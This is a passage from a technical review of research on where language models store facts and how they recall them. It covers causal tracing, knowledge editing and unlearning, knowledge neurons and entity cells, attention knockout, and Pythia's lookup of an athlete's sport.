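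How closely tracing and editing agree also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the average results of tracing and editing across groups of layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in the diffusion model LLaDA but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Ablation and a gradient-based method located the same layers as tracing in both models, so faulty tracing does not explain the low correlation in Dream. It was low because edits kept working well beyond the layers where tracing found strong effects. LLaDA's high correlation is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because it compares layers rather than individual facts.

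### Removing knowledge from known weights

Overriding a fact may be enough to correct an answer, but it isn't enough to remove private or dangerous information, which is the goal of unlearning. The fact's true location might matter more for unlearning, but the evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that locating the mechanism makes unlearning and editing more robust. Controlled experiments by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did not support the common assumption that restricting updates to selected parameters removes unwanted knowledge effectively.

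*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified hundreds of "concept vectors" in two open models. Each is a vector of parameters that encodes a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

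Nobody knows where a trained model really stores a given fact, so a study that uses one location method to define the right answer only measures whether other methods agree with it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before the model learned the facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text and on profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. A text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all.

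They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured whether they changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT that edits early-to-middle feed-forward layers, was the least effective at forgetting. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915 and forgot slightly more than SimNPO while doing less harm to the model's general abilities.

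The difference also showed when the researchers tried to recover the information by briefly training the models to answer questions about other people, then repeatedly prompting the models for the forgotten addresses. The method that used the true locations leaked the fewest addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose what to change, leaked many. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well.

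These results show that a correct location helps when there is one, but not that ordinary training gives facts such a location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The experiment also favoured the informed method, because the profiles that the model had to keep were in different weights from those it had to forget. In an ordinary model, the two may share weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examined this overlap by varying the model while keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep. The rank-one update has the same limitation. Even at the right layer, it changes the output for every other subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's.

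## Finding single neurons tied to a fact or an entity

Causal tracing and ROME operate on whole layers or whole patterns of activation. Other researchers have searched for individual neurons that contribute to one fact or respond to one person or place. Hundreds of neurons are active in a layer at once, but a few of them could matter far more than the rest.

### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the answer

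*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method and applied it to BERT-base, a 2018 model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so every position can use the words on both sides. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), one prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". The researchers examined neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

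Let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the right answer to prompt $x$ when one neuron has the activation $w$, and let $\bar w$ be that neuron's actual activation. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

This technique, integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the changes in the answer's probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum of $m=20$ steps:

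$$\mathrm{Attr}\approx\frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

A single gradient, taken at the actual activation, could miss an important neuron. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is $1/(1+e^{-(w-1)})$, where $w$ is the neuron's activation, and the actual activation is 6. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient times the activation is only 0.04. But raising the activation from 0 to 6 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.99. The integral gives the full difference of 0.72, and the 20-step sum gives 0.70.

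Because the formula varies one neuron and holds the others fixed, the integral always equals $P_x(\bar w)-P_x(0)$. This is how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. The score therefore measures whether a neuron is needed, and it will be low if other neurons can compensate for its loss.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these might contribute to the grammar of the sentence or to a particular word in it, so the researchers repeated the search with other wordings of the same fact. They kept only neurons that appeared for more than 70% of the wordings. They then adjusted this percentage for each relation, in steps of five points, until facts had an average of two to five neurons each.

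### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The test covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with 8.63 wordings per relation on average. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure but scored each neuron by its activation.

| | Attribution score | Activation as score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
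| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change after doubling their activations | +31.2% | −1.3% |

The researchers tuned the filter to return two to five neurons, so the first row isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four. The selection also partly explains the effect of zeroing, because a high score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the answer's probability. Doubling the activation is a better test. The score only covers activations between zero and the actual value, so the selection doesn't guarantee that a higher activation will raise that probability. The percentages are relative changes, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may leave the same answer in first place.

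Two facts with the same relation share more than one of their four or so neurons, so some of these neurons may respond to the relation rather than to one particular fact. Others may promote the answer. A neuron that makes the model more likely to output "Asia" could count as a knowledge neuron for the continent of Kuwait and of many other Asian countries.

Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. At the blank, it averaged 0.485 when the sentence contained both the subject and the blanked-out answer, and 0.019 when the sentence contained the subject and the blank replaced a random word. This comparison changes both the content of the sentence and whether the blank is where the answer belongs. The individual examples are more informative. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin "the capital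 and largest city of Ireland", and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. The answer was Dublin both times, so these neurons do more than promote that word, though they may respond to mentions of capitals in general.

Changing the neurons' writing weights had a moderate effect. The researchers subtracted the embedding of the old answer from these weights and added eight times the embedding of the new one. BERT then gave the new answer for 34.4% of the facts, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They also set the writing weights of the 20 most common neurons for a relation to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on that relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose only from 120.3 to 121.6. A small set of neurons can thus affect a whole relation, which again suggests that many of them aren't specific to one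 fact.

### Different neurons for different wordings

If a few neurons store a fact, the search should find the same ones however the prompt is worded. Dai and colleagues' filter can't test this, because it discards the neurons that differ between wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured the agreement before filtering, in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. If $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of neurons found for wording $i$, their consistency score is

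$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one }\mathcal N_i}{\text{number of neurons in any }\mathcal N_i}$$

For example, if three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}, only one of the eight distinct neurons, a, appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/8.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. In LLaMA3-8b, three attribution methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. The corresponding figures were 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. A second way of setting the threshold gave 70% for both LLaMA models, so the apparent rise from LLaMA2-7b to LLaMA3-8b isn't reliable. They also report a highly significant difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they had used those scores to form the two groups, so almost any data would have produced such a difference.

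The scores themselves are harder to dismiss, because even the facts that counted as consistent in LLaMA3-8b averaged only 0.16 to 0.19 under the first threshold. On average, fewer than a fifth of their neurons appeared for more than one wording.

Noisy attribution could explain the poor agreement, so Chen and colleagues also zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure score was 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Zeroing the neurons from all the wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 for inconsistent facts, but more than doubled the model's perplexity.

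Chen and colleagues conclude that many knowledge neurons are tied to a query rather than a fact, and that attention helps select which of them become active. The erasure results support the first claim for the neurons these methods find, but they don't show whether all wordings of a fact use a shared representation elsewhere in the model, such as at the subject's tokens.

### Neurons for singular and plural

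Niu and colleagues asked whether Dai and colleagues' method finds anything specific to facts. They applied it in BERT to determiner-noun agreement, one of the patterns they also studied with causal tracing. They placed each of 283 determiner-noun pairs in 1,000 sentences and searched for neurons that contributed to predicting the correct determiner across those sentences.

One neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers appeared for every combination with the plural "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh layer, appeared for 93% of combinations with the singular "this" and 75% with "that". Neither appeared for combinations of the other grammatical number. By the researchers' measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the top layers.

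When Niu and colleagues zeroed the plural neuron, BERT gave lower probabilities to other plural words, including "both", "several" and "various". The neuron therefore responds to something more general than the four determiners in the search. The probability of "scattered" also fell, even though it can describe a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, the neuron seems to track which words usually accompany plurals, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

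Zeroing these neurons rarely changed the model's choice. In the set of sentences with the largest reported change, BERT's accuracy at choosing the right determiner fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons changed the intended fact in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

These results and the tests of ROME are the basis for Niu and colleagues' view that feed-forward layers store patterns of expression, not knowledge. That description fits the neurons in this experiment well. The search examines the position where the model predicts the next word, and it finds neurons that make certain words more likely. It works equally well for grammar, which shows that it locates contributions to any kind of answer.

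The small effect on BERT's choices is weaker evidence for the conclusion. If a model gives an answer nearly all the probability, it can lose one contributing neuron and still rank that answer first, especially if other neurons have similar effects. The conclusion also goes beyond what the experiment tested, because neurons that help express an answer at the blank reveal little about what feed-forward layers do earlier, at the subject's name.

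### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for entity cells, which are neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that represents a single person or thing. Unlike Dai and colleagues, who reworded prompts about a single fact, they varied what the prompts mentioned about a single subject, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron at the last token of the name.

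Activations vary widely between neurons, so the researchers first measured each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 generic prompts. They then converted an activation $a$ on prompt $x_i$ to a standard scale and computed a stability score $S$ from the results:

$$z(x_i)=\frac{a(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad S=\frac{\big(\mathrm{mean}_i\,z(x_i)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}_i\,z(x_i)+\epsilon}$$

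The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

| Neuron | $z$ on two prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 10 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| B | 4 and 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| C | 3.00 and 3.01 | 3.005 | 0.005 | about 1,800 |

In this invented example, A beats B because it is steadier, as intended. But C beats both despite responding much less strongly, because its two values happen to be almost equal. Such coincidences are a risk because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about 530,000 neurons. A high score is therefore only a reason to test a neuron further.

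The researchers searched seven models for neurons tied to 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from 2024, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also common words.

Different forms of a name often led to the same neuron. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", for example, led to the same one in layer 2. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. These results suggest that such a neuron responds to the entity rather than to one sequence of tokens.

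The full list of cells contains some evidence against this. "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" have the same cell, although one is a city and the other a football club. "Troy" shares its cell with "Helen of Troy", and "Japan" with "Empire of Japan". The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token. At least some cells may therefore represent a word or place name shared by several entities.

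### Suppressing and activating a cell

To test whether a cell matters for recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required that recall drop substantially for the target entity without the model breaking down in general.

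Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 is a stronger intervention than ablation, because it subtracts three times the neuron's normal contribution from the residual stream. The test shows that the neuron's output affects recall of one entity far more than others, but not that the model would fail to recall that entity without the neuron.

The second test activated a cell when the entity's name was absent. It worked like this for Obama:

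1. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At the position of X, they set the model's activations to the average over many entities.
3. They moved the activation of the Obama cell away from this average, towards and usually beyond its value for the real name.
4. They checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

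With the names in place, the model passed this check on 109 of 262 questions about the entities with approved cells. On those questions, activating the right cell recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's cell. Activating several cells instead of one increased the number of successes only from 41 to 42 of 79 entities.

Several choices made success easier. The average vector may already represent X as some well-known entity, so the cell only has to indicate which one. For each entity, Yona and colleagues also reported the best result from nine strengths, ranging from 1 to 200 times the normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this can make the result look better than a fixed strength would. Taking the best of nine probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if wrong cells succeeded 1.8% of the time at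 every strength, it would raise their success rate to at most about 16%. Driving a cell at many times its usual strength shows what its output can do, which may differ from what the cell does in ordinary text.

Activating one neuron in an early layer can lead the model to an answer even if that neuron's weights don't contain it. Hochman and colleagues found that a subject's tokens usually need processing by several layers. They suggest that a layer on such a path might extract part of the answer from the model's weights, prepare the subject's vector for that extraction, or convert the result into a form the model can use. An entity cell best fits the role of preparing the subject's vector. Yona and colleagues likewise describe the cells as access points to factual circuits spread over the model.

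### Weaker results in other models

Training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons in the resulting model passed the suppression test. Chance matches between two prompts would be unlikely to survive further training, so the overlap is good evidence that most of the neurons aren't artifacts of the stability score.

In other families the evidence is much thinner. This table counts the entities that passed each test, with up to five cells activated per entity:

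| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B had the best success rate outside the Qwen family, but suppressing a neuron in it also harmed recall of the control entity. In the four non-Qwen models, the top neurons were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper, and different forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. The newer Qwen3-8B again had its neurons in early layers, but their effects were weaker than in Qwen2.5-7B.

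Yona and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may explain the differences. The other models may also identify entities with groups of neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. The entities were also all popular. A model may have a dedicated neuron for Obama and none for a little-known politician, since a neuron for every entity would waste parameters.

### The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small

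In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested whether the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, retrieves facts. Balogh gave the model 160 factual prompts and ranked the vocabulary by the layer's own output. The right answer was in the top ten for only 18 prompts, and its typical rank was about 1,900. The successes were mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For 15 questions about capitals, the answer never reached the top ten.

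Balogh then looked for knowledge neurons in this layer, using integrated gradients to pick the top 20 neurons for each of 20 prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whatever the fact was about. If the top neurons stored single facts, a prompt about Paris should have had different ones from a prompt about Jupiter. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that Balogh had already linked to general properties of the text, such as clause boundaries.

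Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh explains that these neurons push the model towards common words like "the", and that removing them lets the factual signal from attention through. But by Dai and colleagues' formula, removing a neuron with a high positive score lowers the answer's probability. The increase is possible if the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or if removing 20 neurons together has a different effect from removing each alone. Balogh's test also omits the original requirement that the neurons recur across different wordings of a fact.

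Balogh describes the layer as a switch that adjusts a nearly finished prediction. Seven of its neurons are active on most tokens. On average, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 when none of the seven was active and lowered it by 0.020 when all of them were. But Balogh's earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), reports that removing the layer increases perplexity by 10.1% even when all seven are active, compared with 43.3% when the seven do not agree.

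These results are good evidence that the last layer of one small model from 2019 does little retrieval, but they don't show that feed-forward layers in general lack facts. The last layer would look the same if earlier feed-forward layers recalled the fact, as Meng and colleagues proposed. Balogh notes that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model have a different task, because the right answer doesn't yet rank high there. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

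### Why the searches find different depths

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in Llama-2 whose activation separates prompts about one relation, such as a company's chief executive, from prompts about others. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of the prompt and kept the 3,000 neurons that separated the prompts best. Most were in the middle layers, a different depth from those found in the other searches described here. They counted the outputs of all three matrices of a gated layer as neurons, which is broader than the usual definition.

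Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on most relations, even for subjects that hadn't appeared in the search. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. But accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one of the two models, and zeroing more neurons affected more facts. The neurons also weren't exclusive to one relation. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though these two relations also had many subjects in common.

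| Study | Constant across prompts | Where it reads neurons | What earns a high score | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | One fact | The blank | The answer becomes less likely without the neuron | Top layers of BERT |
| Liu and colleagues | One relation | All tokens, averaged | Activation differs from that on other relations | Middle layers of Llama-2 |
| Yona and colleagues | One entity | Last token of the name | Strong activation that varies little | First six layers of Qwen2.5-7B |

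The depths aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ as well as the methods. But we would expect much of this pattern from the selection rules alone. BERT starts with the same vector at the blank for every question, so a neuron there can respond to Ireland only after attention has brought in information about it. Neurons that make "Dublin" a more likely answer are therefore likely to be in later layers.

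At the last token of a name, the model can identify the entity as soon as attention has combined the name's tokens. The stability score also favors early layers. In "The origin of Donald Trump", the word "origin" comes before the name, so attention can carry it to the name's position. As a layer receives more of this context, its neurons may vary more between prompts, which lowers their score. Neurons that contain a particular attribute of Trump would score poorly if they became active only in prompts about that attribute.

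Neurons from both ends could therefore help recall the same fact. One neuron might help identify the Space Needle at the token "le", and another might make "Seattle" a more likely output at "of", even if neither neuron contains the link between the landmark and the city.

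## How a fact travels from the subject to the answer

Only attention can carry information about the Space Needle from the token "le" to the token "of". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this movement by blocking it at chosen layers, a method called attention knockout.

### Blocking attention between positions

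At each position $r$, an attention head gives a score to every position $c$ that it can read from. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. To block a connection in one layer, Geva and colleagues set its score to minus infinity in all of that layer's heads:

$$s_{r,c}^{(j)}=-\infty\quad\text{for every head } j$$

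Suppose a head at "of" gives the positions "le", "city" and "of" the scores 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking "le" changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

Causal tracing tests which states can restore the answer. Restoring the clean state at "le" in layer 15 could help because attention copies from that state in layer 16, or because it copies from a later state in layer 35. Tracing doesn't distinguish these cases. Knockout shows in which layers the answer depends on attention from the final position to the subject, but not which layers put the information at the subject.

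Blocking one layer has little effect if the same information passes through its neighbours, so the researchers blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Some information can still get through, either in earlier layers or via another word such as "city".

They used about 1,200 facts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they stopped the final token from attending either to the subject or to the other words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation before it receives information about the subject. Geva and colleagues propose three steps:

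1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the final token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

### Enriching the subject

To test for enrichment, "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and measured what share of its top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average embedding of the subject's tokens, so the model must add most of these associations later. In layer 22 of GPT-J, the top tokens for Joe Montana included "NFL", "quarterback"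 and "football".

The researchers also set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the share again at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early feed-forward outputs reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the early feed-forward site that Meng and colleagues found. But these layers may matter only for identifying the subject.

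Words that occur in the same article as a subject aren't necessarily facts about it, and some of the many associations in the subject's vector are wrong. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Models also differ in how much they depend on attention and on feed-forward layers. In Choe and colleagues' version of this test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, as most Qwen models did, while LLaMA-3.1-8B behaved more like the GPT models. Model family therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

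### Extracting the attribute

For the third step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at the final token. In GPT-2 XL, the top token matched the model's answer in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the queries, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention-layer figure fell to 30.2%.

When an attention layer extracted the right attribute, that attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention wasn't just copying the strongest association. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When later attention layers received an early version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early versions of the other words' vectors reduced the rate less.

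Some heads seem to contain facts themselves. A head's weights include a matrix $W_{VO}$ that converts what the head reads into what it writes. If the columns of $E$ are token embeddings, then

$$G=E^{\top}W_{VO}E$$

has a row for each token the head might read and a column for each token it might promote. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens included the right attribute. In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads contained hundreds of them.

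This evidence is approximate because $G$ treats the head's input as a plain token embedding, while the head reads an enriched vector. But it agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention-only models can store facts. A feed-forward layer may supply a vector that identifies the subject, and a head may supply part of the link from that vector to the answer.

Later experiments complicate the idea that the model finishes building the subject's vector before using it. Hochman and colleagues took the vector from the layer after which the subject needs no more processing and supplied it to all higher layers, while the lower layers processed a different subject. Llama-3.1-8B then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen3-8B on 56.1%. When they let the model build the correct subject's vector and then replaced it with another subject's, both models failed on more than 99%.

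The finished vector is therefore necessary but often insufficient. For about half of the facts in Llama and 64% in Qwen, at least one layer along the way also had to pass information to later words. About 15% of the paths needed this as early as layer 0, before Hochman and colleagues expected the model to have computed the attribute. Some of the failures may also have come from conflicting information, since the lower layers were processing the wrong subject.

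### Adding up partial answers

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less selective process in the open model Pythia-2.8B. Many components promoted the right answer along with wrong ones, and the right answer scored highest because several of them promoted it.

To separate these contributions, they used the fact that a head's output is a sum over the positions it reads. Ignoring normalization, position $i$ adds

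$$A_i\; e_w\cdot(W_{VO}\,x_i)$$

to the logit of token $w$, where $A_i$ is the attention weight, $x_i$ the vector at that position and $e_w$ the output embedding of $w$. They could then measure how much of a head's support for an answer came from the subject and how much from the relation. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

| Component | Main source | What it promotes |
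|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | "country" | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Attributes of the Colosseum and many countries |
| Feed-forward layers at the final token | The final token's own vector | Many countries |

They classified a head as a subject head for a relation if the subject's average contribution was more than ten times the relation's, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads often extracted attributes that were irrelevant to the relation in the prompt. For example, one still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promoted much the same attributes whatever the subject was, and replacing their activations with those from other prompts didn't reduce performance on average.

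An invented example for "The Space Needle is in the city of" shows how two unspecific contributions can produce a specific answer:

| Token | Added from the subject | Added from the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Washington | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only tokens, "Seattle" would have a probability of 0.48 from the subject's contribution alone, 0.32 from the relation's alone, and 0.81 from both together. This combined effect may explain some of the queries for which Geva and colleagues found no extraction, because their test required a single layer to rank the answer first.

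In this example, the relation raises the logits of "Seattle" and "Paris" equally, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the well-known research on sentences about John and Mary for this reason. That research compared the two names, which explained how the model picks one of them, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers at the final token promoted many countries or sports without favouring the right one. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that early feed-forward layers help recall facts, because they measured only direct effects on the output at the end of the prompt.

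Their account also suggests why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. If the model adds a fact about Canada at the word "Canada" and later heads extract "Ottawa" from there, nothing in this process links "Ottawa" back to "Canada". Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, but it fits the one-directional edits that Niu and colleagues observed.

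The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was in the model's top ten. The researchers found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

### How Pythia finds an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B predicted whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes for whom the model assigned the right sport a probability above 50%. Since many people are called Michael or Jordan, the model usually has to combine the parts of a name to identify the athlete.

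The Google DeepMind team first removed as much of the model as possible. Several attention heads read the sport from the last token of the name, and one head in layer 16 was especially important. The researchers multiplied that head's weights by the output embeddings of the three sports to get a linear readout. Replacing all the computation from layer 16 onwards with this readout reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The original accuracy was 100% because of how they chose the athletes, and random guessing would get about 33%.

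The same readout identified the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. The sentence around the name and attention from layer 2 onwards hardly mattered. When the researchers removed both, accuracy was 85% using the feed-forward layers up to layer 6, and 94% when they included enough later ones.

For two-token names, they reduced the process to a sum and a lookup. Attention in layers 0 and 1 adds a representation of the first name to that of the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then convert this sum into a vector from which the sport is easy to read. This reduced model was 86% accurate on the selected athletes. These few layers are therefore nearly enough for the task, but the result doesn't show how their neurons perform it.

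#### Looking up a name in one step

The simplest hypothesis that the Google DeepMind team tested was that individual neurons recognize combinations of names. If $m$ is 1 when the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+j-1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. To save neurons, each neuron could recognize several athletes and each athlete could activate several neurons. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but such errors could cancel out over many neurons.

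Two results count against this explanation. Performance fell significantly when the researchers replaced the signals between layers with averages, especially when they replaced those from layer 2. If each neuron needed only the original names, the five layers could work in parallel without these signals. The researchers also tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts, although under this explanation the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers were years.

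They also measured whether the neurons connected to the important head in layer 16 combined the names themselves. For a neuron with average activation $a$, they computed

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan})-a(\text{other Jordans})-a(\text{other Michaels})+a(\text{neither name})$$

This quantity is zero if the neuron adds evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. The nonlinearity in these neurons contributed a median of only 23% of the combined signal that reached the head, so earlier neurons must have already combined the names. This rules out a simple one-step lookup.

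#### Scrambling names before looking them up

Another hypothesis was that early layers scramble the names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith get almost unrelated vectors, and that later layers assign a sport to each vector. The researchers call this hash and lookup, after hash functions, which turn similar inputs into very different codes.

Probe accuracy for the sport started at about 50% and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. This conflicts with the strict form of the hypothesis, which predicts that a probe can't find the sport until the lookup begins. Names of known athletes also produced larger feed-forward outputs than unfamiliar combinations of names, which pure scrambling wouldn't explain.

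The layers did scramble names to some extent. A linear function $f$ would satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan})+f(\text{Tim Duncan})=f(\text{Michael Duncan})+f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

The team measured how far the layers departed from the equation, on a scale where 0 means the equation holds and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than unrelated ones. Most feed-forward outputs scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 after the researchers shuffled the weights. The trained layers therefore break up the names more than an arbitrary nonlinear layer would. The layers may also combine scrambling with gradual lookup, but the researchers found it very hard to design a test that could refute this possibility.

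#### A baseball neuron and the limits of explanation

One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its function was to strengthen a baseball signal already present. It also seemed polysemantic, since on Wikipedia text it responded to "External" in "External Links".

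The Google DeepMind researchers considered their attempt to explain the whole lookup mostly a failure, and they argue that memorization may leave nothing more to explain. A network that recognizes images can use general features such as edges, but knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help work out Donovan Mitchell's. A list of a neuron's activations for every athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, would describe the neuron, but that list is itself a lookup table and may have no simpler meaning.

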